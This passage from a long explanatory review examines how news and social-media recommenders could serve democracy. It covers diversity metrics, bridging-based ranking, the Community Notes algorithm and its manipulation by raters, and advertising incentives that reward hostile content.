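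The automatic labels are another weakness. The software counted a person as a minority voice if it couldn't link their name to a Wikipedia page, so an unknown shopkeeper from the majority would count but a famous campaigner for a minority would not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this method greatly oversimplified. For viewpoints, the software counted mentions of politicians and parties, which shows who appears in an article but not whether the article supports them. The researchers present the measures as a way for editors and engineers to discuss what they want, rather than as thresholds that a feed must meet.

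Researchers have since tried to improve both the labels and the recommendations. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) proposes diversifying recommendations by how articles frame an issue, such as treating immigration as a question of cost or of security, and uses RADio's measures to assess the result. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a recommender designed to meet targets its operator sets in advance. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies the democratic models earlier, when the software gathers candidate articles. A later ranking step cannot add a viewpoint missing from those candidates.

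### Recommending across political coordinates

In *Constructing Political Coordinates*, Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find articles that challenge a particular reader. Most recommenders match a reader with people who have similar tastes and suggest what those people liked, but this one matches the reader with people who have opposing political leanings.

A neural network learns to split its numerical summary of each article into two parts, one that predicts the outlet's political leaning and one that contains no information about it. Averaging the political parts of the articles someone has read, with more weight on those they liked, gives that reader's political profile. The software then measures the distance from this profile to those of nine typical Americans, such as a "solid liberal" or a "core conservative". It finds the eight readers whose pattern of distances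 is most opposed to this reader's, adds others who resemble those eight, and recommends what this group liked.

Earl and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated readers, built from survey data, and articles from 41 American outlets. They rated the articles' political leanings from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), and measured the distance between the recommended articles on each topic and those the reader had already read on it. If someone had read only articles at −1 and now received only articles at 1, the distance would be 2. The average distance was 1.64 for the tested method, compared with 1.00 for a conventional recommender.

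The coordinates also avoided some crude results. When the researchers chose opposing readers by their article ratings alone, core conservatives received 107 technology recommendations, all from very liberal outlets. With the coordinates, they received 46, and the average leaning was −0.91.

However, the simulated readers clicked on 41 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 64 per cent for the conventional recommender. Earl and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to recommend articles that people wouldn't normally choose. But a publisher would notice losing more than a third of its clicks, and real readers could also leave the site, which the simulated readers couldn't do.

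The scale also reflects American politics. It rates outlets on a single line from liberal to conservative, and every article takes its outlet's rating, so a dry report on a trade treaty counts as conservative if a conservative paper publishes it. Earl and colleagues reply that the method could work in any language, provided someone has rated the outlets, and that it can handle readers with mixed views, such as Americans who lean left on health care and right on immigration. But the ratings still come from one line, which is a poor fit for a country whose parties divide separately over taxes, Europe and regional independence.

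RADio avoids this problem by accepting any number of parties as separate categories, but it does not account for how close the parties are to one another. Replacing a moderate left-wing article with a far-left one can change the score as much as replacing it with a far-right one.

### What newsrooms have tried

Public broadcasters have struggled to turn their values into software. Vrijenhoek and colleagues quote BBC staff who wrote in 2021 that they still needed measures to capture their editorial guidelines, and staff at the German broadcaster ZDF who found public values harder to evaluate than ordinary machine-learning results. RADio was also difficult to adopt. *RADio-* (2024), which presents a simplified version of the code, acknowledges that the original was slow and hard to reuse.

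Commercial publishers have run larger trials, with simpler kinds of diversity. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a 34-day experiment with about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*. Editors choose the first four articles on the front page, a few others lower down, and the pool from which software fills the rest. Before the experiment, the software ranked articles by popularity, recency and past performance. During it, each reader's predicted interest made up 20 per cent of the ranking score for half the subscribers.

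These subscribers clicked on 60 per cent of the articles they saw, compared with 52 per cent in the other group. Most of the difference arose because they scrolled less, seeing 12 per cent fewer articles while clicking on 1 per cent more. Views were also spread slightly more evenly across sections such as world news, culture and sport. An index on which 0 means a perfectly even spread and 1 means complete concentration fell from 0.650 to 0.615. *Aftenposten* then adopted the personalised version.

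Personalisation increased diversity because the old ranking had pushed the same popular articles to everyone. The index also pools all readers, so it can improve even if each person's selection becomes narrower. Bengani and colleagues describe this happening with podcasts on Spotify, where personalisation made individual listening 11.5 per cent less diverse but increased the diversity of listening overall by almost 6 per cent. The *Aftenposten* figures can't rule out the same pattern.

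At NU.nl, a free Dutch news site, editors worried that personalisation would narrow the range of topics each reader saw. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes two remedies. The first takes the best article from each topic in turn. With only six topics, this often gave readers subjects that didn't interest them, and two articles on the same topic could still be nearly identical. The second starts with the articles that best match the reader and repeatedly removes the one most similar to the rest. It closely resembles the method that Logé proposed but had not tested.

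In a two-week trial on the live site, the second method produced more varied lists and drew more clicks when a language model judged similarity. In a follow-up study, readers also found its recommendations more relevant. The first method was the baseline, so these results mainly show that one way of diversifying beat another. The most prominent personalised articles appeared in positions 9 to 13 on the homepage, below eight chosen by editors.

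Both sites therefore combine two democratic models on one page. Everyone sees the same main stories, as participatory democrats would want, while the stories lower down depend more on personal taste. But neither trial measured viewpoints, so neither can show whether anyone saw an opposing opinion.

### How readers respond to opposing views

Mulder, Inel and colleagues tested recommendations with diverse viewpoints on more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news service. People were willing to read the recommended articles, and presentation significantly affected whether they did. *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a purpose-built news app. Users considered diverse recommendations about as useful as ones based on their preferences, and diverse recommendations were associated with greater tolerance of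 opposing views.

Whether such a feed makes people less hostile is a separate question, and it is not a test of success under every democratic model. Someone who favours the critical model may want readers to become angrier about injustice. Hostility matters more to deliberative democrats because they hope for mutual understanding.

The most direct evidence comes from *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Participants used a working recommender containing real articles about migration. One version favoured articles that matched their politics, another offered a politically balanced selection, and a control group received random articles.

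In both countries, the version that matched people's politics pushed moderates further apart on the issues, though it did not increase their affective polarisation. This counts against a purely liberal feed. In Germany, the balanced version reduced affective polarisation among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views. The same pattern did not appear in the United States, and the German result concerns subgroups and a single topic, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, a deliberative feed would help moderates, who are the easiest to reconcile, but make people with extreme views more hostile.

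Other trials give little reason to expect large effects. *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023) compared 78 people whose feed prioritised news about small parties with 65 who saw the news as published. A trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

Nicolas Mattis presented a larger experiment at a 2024 conference, according to a summary on the research blog Snurblog. About 700 people in the Netherlands read news selections that varied in their amount of emotional language and share of minority voices. A single session had at best very small effects on readers' support for policies, tolerance of other groups and of political outcomes, and political participation. The most extreme selections may also have made readers less satisfied. Defenders can reply that one session is a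 poor test of a feed that people would use for years, and that a deliberative feed succeeds if readers understand an argument they still reject.

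## The case for ranking posts by approval across political groups

In the German trial described above, a politically balanced selection of news made people with extreme views more hostile. Supporters of bridging-based ranking have long worried about this risk. They would rank posts higher when both sides value them, instead of giving each side equal space.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the aim as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. They cite research suggesting that showing people their opponents' posts indiscriminately can worsen relations. Hostile posts often draw the most engagement, so a recommender that has to show each side the other's posts could do so by showing insults. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley,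 similarly distinguishes showing people more content from the other side from showing them more of that side's *bridging* content.

Readers can approve of a post without agreeing with it. A conservative may find a liberal's post about tax fair and worth reading, and still reject its conclusion. Ovadya and Thorburn want to keep political conflict but make it more productive. They also hope this ranking will change what creators write, since an author who wants a large audience would need to write something opponents can value.

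### Why average approval is not enough

Suppose 70 per cent of a platform's users are on the left and 30 per cent on the right. Post P mocks conservatives, and post Q carefully describes a housing dispute.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average approval | Product of the two rates | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Q | 60% | 55% | 0.585 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

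P has the highest average approval, at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. It would win whenever the left made up more than 60 per cent of the audience. An engagement-based feed could favour P even more strongly for left-wing users, since nine in ten of them like it.

The product of the two rates is higher for Q. This product equals the chance that a randomly chosen left-wing user and a randomly chosen right-wing user would both approve of the post, so the size of each group doesn't matter. Another option is to rank by the lower of the two rates. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this max-min agreement.

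The two formulas can rank posts differently. A post with 95 per cent approval on the left and 40 per cent on the right beats Q on the product of the two rates (0.38) but not on the lower rate (0.40). The designer therefore has to decide whether strong approval on one side can make up for weak approval on the other.

Both formulas also require the platform to know which group each person belongs to. It could ask people, or infer the groups from their behaviour. Polis, a consultation tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote on each other's comments.

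### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

X's Community Notes is the best-known working example, although it selects corrections and doesn't rank feeds. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the algorithm that they developed at Twitter. It predicts each rating with this formula:

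predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the leniency of rater u, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and note n on a line of viewpoints. If f_u and f_n have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, and it determines whether the note appears.

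The software has no data on how anyone votes. It adjusts all these numbers together until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, and people who rate notes alike end up close together on the line. It also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily for helpfulness and leniency than for viewpoint, so it attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can.

To see the effect, suppose every rater has a baseline (μ + i_u) of 0.3 and sits at either +1 or −1 on the line. If each note has many ratings, the fit gives roughly these results:

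| Ratings from the +1 camp | Ratings from the −1 camp | Note's viewpoint (f_n) | Note's helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | All 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| All 1 | All 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All 1 | None | 0.58 | 0.12 |

A note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40, so only the first note would appear. In the last row, only one camp rated the note, so its helpfulness and viewpoint must add up to 0.7, but the ratings don't determine how to divide that total. The uneven penalty assigns five-sixths of it to viewpoint, while equal penalties would split it evenly and give a helpfulness of 0.35.

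The 2022 version fitted the model twice. After the first round, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66 per cent of the time, then recalculated the scores without them.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the threshold of 0.40 is still in force. A note's viewpoint must now also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and its helpful ratings must outnumber the unhelpful ones by a set margin. X refits the model every hour, using data from about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings once the main model has assessed them. AI accounts now write some of the notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts, whose notes go through the same human ratings.

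This caution makes the system slow. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on helpfulness has the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every new note. If a note's real ratings average 0.5 above what the raters' leniency and viewpoints would predict, the note needs 36 real ratings to reach 0.40. X publishes only about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

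The notes that do appear seem to work as corrections. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this type of algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by a simple supermajority of raters. Republicans also found the algorithm's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Democrats about 3 points. The 41 per cent may overstate the effect because the team used that survey to choose between algorithms, and a follow-up survey found a reduction of about 26 per cent. Neither survey tested whether people felt warmer towards their political opponents.

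### Scoring posts that nobody has rated

A platform can't wait for 36 ratings before ranking a post, but a language model can score the text immediately. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained classifiers on human ratings of 11,973 online comments to recognise qualities such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used these classifiers to reorder people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. One version ranked posts by the average of these scores, and another also subtracted points for qualities such as insult and moral outrage. Each version moved posts by an average of about 30 per cent of the list's length.

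These classifiers score how a post is written, not who approves of it, so a courteous post that appeals only to the left can outrank a blunt one that both sides value. Some evidence suggests that the qualities they measure matter to readers. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) compared comments ranked by these two qualities with comments shown newest first. Under political articles, readers found the reordered comments more respectful, informative, trustworthy and interesting. Under an article about dining, ranking by constructiveness improved only how informative the comments seemed.

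Another version in the trial by Stray and colleagues is closer to the example of P and Q. It used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the lower score determined its priority. A post with scores of 5 and 2 would therefore not qualify.

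This method can assess a post as soon as it appears, but it replaces real approval with a model's guesses about hypothetical Republicans and Democrats. The researchers did not systematically check these guesses against the opinions of real partisans. The model may have relied on stereotypes, which is a weakness in a tool meant to help the two sides understand each other. The trial found a small average reduction in affective polarisation across its five ranking methods.

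### What platforms have tried themselves

Platforms have disclosed little about using cross-group approval in their main feeds. Ovadya and Thorburn cite leaked Facebook documents that mention experiments with "diverse positive motifs", patterns of interaction used to identify positive conversations. Stray and colleagues report that Meta, Facebook's owner, also used cross-group approval to help rank comments.

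X began a public pilot in June 2025. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), a few American Community Notes contributors would be prompted to rate posts that had attracted certain early likes. X would use the ratings to help develop an open-source algorithm for identifying posts liked by people with different perspectives. Social Media Today reported that X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach, though they might later help to "spotlight" posts. The scoring formula in X's 2026 code, described earlier, still adds up predictions about one reader's actions.

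Platforms have gone further with corrections. Meta has introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Laprevotte reports that Meta published only 6 per cent of proposed notes and considered the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand the pilot to more countries.

### How a minority view can disappear

Bridging is fair to the two camps in that neither can push a post to the top without the other's approval. An exposure constraint protects a viewpoint's visibility whether or not anyone else likes it, so the two kinds of fairness conflict when a view is unpopular with both camps.

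Suppose 5 per cent of users belong to a religious minority that wants an exemption from a new law. A post making their case wins approval from 95 per cent of them, but only 15 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right. The product of the left's and right's approval is 0.015, compared with 0.33 for post Q, so the post is unlikely to rank near the top of a bridging feed. Counting the minority as a third group would give its members a say over other people's posts but do little for their own, because low approval from the two larger groups would still keep the score low.

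A post can also rank highly because both sides share a prejudice. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that hostility towards a disadvantaged minority may unite people on the left and right, and that designers may need extra rules to avoid rewarding it.

Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose instead that an opinion's visibility should match its share among users. The religious minority's view would then receive about 5 per cent of the exposure. This standard is close to the participatory model of news described earlier, and it requires the platform to label opinions and count how many users hold each one.

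Platforms may also be able to protect minorities without giving up on better conversations. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) warn that ranking comments by civility or similar qualities can hide legitimate views. They propose justified representation, a rule from voting theory. If a list has ten places and a tenth of the readers all approve of the same comment, the list must include a comment that at least one of those readers approves of. The researchers found that the rule increased the range of viewpoints and was compatible with ranking for engagement or conversational quality.

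The protection is modest. A group of 5 per cent would qualify only if the list had at least twenty places. Even then, the list would comply if a single member of the group liked some other comment on it. A small minority that wants its own argument heard would still need an exposure constraint.

### Blandness and suppressed dissent

The easiest way for a post to win approval from both groups is to avoid politics. If 80 per cent of each group approves of a cat video, the product of its approval rates is 0.64, almost twice that of post Q. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging might mainly promote such material, which would leave political discussion no better.

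Designers can avoid this by comparing political posts only with one another. In the version based on imaginary Republicans and Democrats, Stray and colleagues replaced posts about political or social issues with other posts on such issues, and kept these to at least 15 per cent of the feed so that cat videos couldn't crowd them out.

Even among political posts, however, bridging may favour the least contentious subjects, as Community Notes does. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X published 27 per cent of notes about scams and fraud, but only about 7 per cent of those about elections or immigration. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 1.9 million notes in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026) and concluded that requiring cross-party support leaves divisive content with too few corrections. ISD's *The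 trust consensus paradox* also reports that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished.

Critics also worry that this kind of ranking could suppress dissent more generally. Some social movements succeeded by making people angry long before they were popular, and a feed that required approval from both camps could have hidden them. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the argument that even destructive conflict can drive social change. They also cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for political violence.

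They reply that bridging should be one consideration among several, and that critics should compare it with engagement-based ranking, which also determines which movements people hear about. A campaigner who can win over some opponents might do better under bridging than in a feed that rewards outrage. This is a reasonable defence of giving bridging some weight in a feed, but it is less persuasive for a system like Community Notes, where a lack of agreement can leave a false claim uncorrected during an election.

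### Gaming the ratings

Bridging makes one kind of manipulation harder, because mass approval from one camp is not enough. But it also gives accounts a reason to pose as members of the other camp. An account could rate notes as a typical opponent would until the software placed it on that side, then approve notes that favour its real allies. Laprevotte cites research showing that strategically placed accounts can fake cross-party agreement in this way. In simulations, coordinated groups of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could also suppress helpful notes they targeted.

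In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) observe that the standard model gives all raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology. They propose also estimating each rater's quality, so that unreliable accounts count for less. Any such measure needs care, since X's original rule of dropping raters who often disagreed with the outcome could remove honest dissenters along with saboteurs.

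Laprevotte suggests publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. The rule compares support and opposition from each camp separately, and the note must still qualify after one more rating of maximum opposition. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75 per cent of the notes that X had published and 35,945 that X had not. When both systems published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. However, the rule guarantees protection against only one hostile rating, and an organised campaign would submit many.

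These defences concern people who rate notes. If platforms used bridging to choose what appears in feeds, creators would also have a reason to game it, perhaps by insincerely praising the other side. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open what such "bridging-bait" would look like.

### When people disagree along more than one line

Community Notes places everyone on a single line, which largely corresponds to left and right. Wojcik and colleagues chose this in 2022 because a second line made the predictions only slightly more accurate. They expected to add more lines as the number of contributors grew, but X's models still use one.

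Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide among raters, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it to the model reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6 per cent, while adding a third divide reduced it by only a further 0.3 per cent. When they estimated raters' positions without using any notes about Covid-19 or Ukraine, positions on the second divide still helped to predict how those people rated notes on both subjects. This suggests that the divide reflects a real difference in outlook, though it is less certain that the difference is trust in institutions.

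The second divide seems to affect what X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5 per cent of those that caused the least disagreement along the second divide, but 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. A left-wing and a right-wing rater who both trust health agencies might agree that a note about vaccines is helpful, while people who distrust those agencies reject it.

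Adding a second line to the model would not be enough to publish such notes, because their helpfulness scores would stay low. Someone would have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divides, which would result in fewer published notes than now, or across either one, which would result in more.

A bridging feed would face the same decision about which groups to count. If it counted only left and right, a post that united both against health officials could rank highly while deepening the divide between people who trust those officials and people who don't.

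## The case that financial incentives must change first

An exposure guarantee or a bridging formula helps only if a platform adopts it and keeps it after seeing the effect on revenue. Some critics doubt that a company funded by advertising will do so. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal documents in 2021, argued that a platform seeking more engagement will keep prioritising polarising and hateful content. People who share this view want to change what earns platforms money before anyone redesigns the ranking.

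The argument has five steps. Advertisers pay for attention, platforms rank posts by predicted engagement to capture it, hostile posts draw engagement, the ranking spreads those posts further, and creators learn to make more of them. The first two steps are well established, and research supports the next two on at least some platforms. The last step has the weakest evidence, although it could matter most.

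### Advertising, attention and hostile posts

ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) notes that social media companies get the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer and see more ads. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites Twitter's internal trials, in which people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one.

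Hostile posts contribute to this. In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested what happens when people see fewer of them (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed a browser extension. The extension only recorded activity for two weeks, then hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. Text counted as toxic if the software predicted that at least three in ten people would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies, and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 per cent.

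On Facebook, people in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9 per cent) and saw 2.3 fewer ads (27 per cent). At 2022 prices of $6.72 per thousand views, those ads were worth about 1.5 cents per person per day. Twitter users saw 6 per cent fewer ads. A combined index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, so hostile posts added to engagement but were far from its main source.

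The trial had no comparison group in which the extension hid an equal number of harmless posts, so some of the drop could have come from participants having less to read. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so.

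People who opened the comments were not necessarily glad to have seen the post. The researchers asked participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There was some evidence that they wanted more for hateful posts than for neutral ones, but swearing made no significant difference. A platform that counts clicks would treat curiosity about hateful posts as a reason to show more of them.

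### What the ranking adds

Hostile posts might be common in feeds because people follow hostile accounts or because the algorithm promotes such posts. To separate these explanations, Milli and colleagues collected tweets for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they took the first ten tweets in the engagement-based feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement-based selection differed from the chronological one.

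| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last row shows that engagement-based ranking chose political tweets that readers wanted less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. This weakens the argument that such ranking gives people what they want.

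These effects are much larger than the 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found for affective polarisation, but they are for a different outcome. Participants reported how they felt immediately after each tweet, and the feeling may not have lasted. The study may also understate the ranking's effect. People often follow accounts that the recommender has shown them, so the recommender had already influenced the chronological feed.

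In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared how X ranks posts with what people consider important in life. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and collected their feeds. They used a language model to label the values in each post, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

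This gave the researchers two orderings of the 19 values, one by importance to the user and one by how much X's ranking favoured each value. A rank correlation of 1 means the orderings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers made the same comparison for the posts people liked, reposted and replied to.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
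|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking then favoured other values. Across all users the correlation was −0.15. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

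The study compared every user's values with the same estimates of what X's ranking favoured. Its findings are therefore less personal than news coverage suggested. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that X learns what each person hates and shows them more of it. The study's main finding is that X promoted values such as tradition and obeying rules, and demoted caring, which many users ranked higher. A post praising tradition need not be hostile, so the study is better evidence that engagement is a poor guide to people's values than that X spreads hostility.

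Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People tend to like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the engagement they recorded, which implies about 65 replies among 961 usable actions from 149 people.

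X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, supported the explanation in a post on 18 August 2026. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait", because angry replies led to more of the same. According to Bier, X made the predictor count 15 times as much for friends' posts in July, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The post gave no data for that figure. If Bier is right, X fixed much of the problem by changing how much the predictor counted, while still selling advertisements, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the business model has to change first.

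### What creators learn to make

Milli and colleagues measured how the ranking treated posts that people had already written. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking also changes what people write. Experiments on small groups of readers cannot measure this effect, so Clementson sees no contradiction between the mixed results of those experiments and serious risks to the wider supply of information.

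A simple calculation shows how much such an experiment could miss. On an imaginary platform, one post in ten is initially a jibe, and the ranking gives jibes twice the reach of other posts. Each month, creators match the share of jibes they write to the share of views that jibes received the month before.

| Month | Jibes as a share of posts written | Jibes as a share of posts seen |
|---|---|---|
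| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 31% | 47% |
| 4 | 47% | 64% |

In month 4, researchers give a few volunteers a neutral feed. Jibes make up 47 per cent of what the volunteers see, compared with 64 per cent for everyone else, a difference of 17 percentage points. If the platform had never favoured jibes, the figure would still be 10 per cent, so the full effect is 54 points and the experiment detects less than a third of it. Real creators would adjust more slowly, and many would never write a jibe, so a real experiment could miss much less of the effect.

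Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure this effect. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) supports the logic with a mathematical model in which creators divide their effort between making something good and using tricks that keep people watching. Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement possible if the posts are fixed, but it may perform worse than ranking directly by quality once creators can respond.

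The experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues offers some direct evidence about the supply of toxic posts. People who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. This shows that people become less hostile when they read less hostility, but the experiment didn't change the reward for being rude, so it leaves open how far creators use hostility to gain reach.

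### Facebook's experience since 2018

The best-documented case of creators adapting to a new ranking began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would prioritise posts from friends and family. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes the change as an attempt to reverse a fall in engagement. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", favoured posts likely to attract comments, reshares and emoji reactions, including angry ones.

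Facebook's own researchers concluded that giving heavy weight to reshared material made angry voices louder, according to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021). Some European political parties told the company that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Many parties, including some that had become more negative, worried about the long-term effects on democracy, according to an internal report. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* describes a similar finding that publishers were moving towards outrage and sensationalism because it brought comments and reactions.

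This is unusually direct testimony about supply, but it does not show how common the behaviour was, and a party may find it convenient to blame Facebook for its own tone. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021) reports the company's defence that the change was meant to improve people's experience by prioritising posts that inspired interactions.

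*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates the effects of three ranking changes by comparing what happened after each one with a forecast of what would have happened without it. The 2018 update, which demoted posts from pages of all kinds, changed the make-up of feeds the most. The researchers think political posts survived it because they naturally provoke conversation. They also found that after an earlier change in June 2016, pages produced more political posts, both in number and as a share of their output. However, that change came five months before an American presidential election, when pages had other reasons to post about politics.

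The effects may also have differed by party. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) describes a study of posts by local party organisations. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic ones, even though Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought the ranking might be responsible but said the cause was difficult to establish.

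In early 2021 Facebook moved in the opposite direction and began to give news and political content lower priority. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in the visibility of news to Facebook's ranking changes. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, stopped recommending political posts from unfamiliar accounts on Instagram and Threads unless users asked for them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would bring political recommendations back to Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

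Meta made all these changes while relying on advertising, so its business model did not force it to treat political content in one particular way. But the 2025 reversal shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary restraint. A bridging formula that depended on the goodwill of a platform's managers could be withdrawn just as easily.

### Paying creators

Some platforms also pay creators, through schemes such as TikTok's Creator Rewards and YouTube's Partner Program. X started sharing advertising revenue with creators in 2023. It first based payments on the ads shown among the replies to their posts, so starting an argument could earn them money as well as attention. In late 2024 X announced that it would instead base payments on engagement from its paying subscribers, which still gave creators a reason to provoke a reaction.

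Hostility doesn't always pay, however. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (2024) found that YouTube videos that were more toxic drew more discussion but fewer likes, and had fewer signs that the creator was making money from them. The study compared existing videos, so it cannot show whether toxicity reduced creators' income or whether creators with something to sell were already avoiding controversy.

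Platforms can change these payments by refusing to share advertising revenue with hostile channels, but the channels may have other income. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) found that channels with far-right or anti-feminist content used income sources outside YouTube's advertising scheme more often than comparable channels did, and that many benefited enough to continue without ad revenue. YouTube makes this easy by letting creators link to outside payment services in their video descriptions.

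Attention would still reward creators even if financial incentives changed. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that can motivate creators with money, extra visibility or both. Even when the platform can pay cash, its most profitable policy may be to distort its recommendations to give creators more attention. Under mild conditions, it should reserve cash for the most able creators. In this model, changing the payment rules would directly affect a small group, while everyone else would still be working for attention.

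### Does profit depend on hostility?

The toxic-content experiment shows that a platform can lose some revenue by hiding hostile posts, but not that platforms need polarisation to be profitable. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. Milli and colleagues cite another experiment on Twitter, in which moving politically hostile posts down the feed did not reduce liking or sharing. Any loss seems to depend on the platform and on how carefully the ranking is changed.

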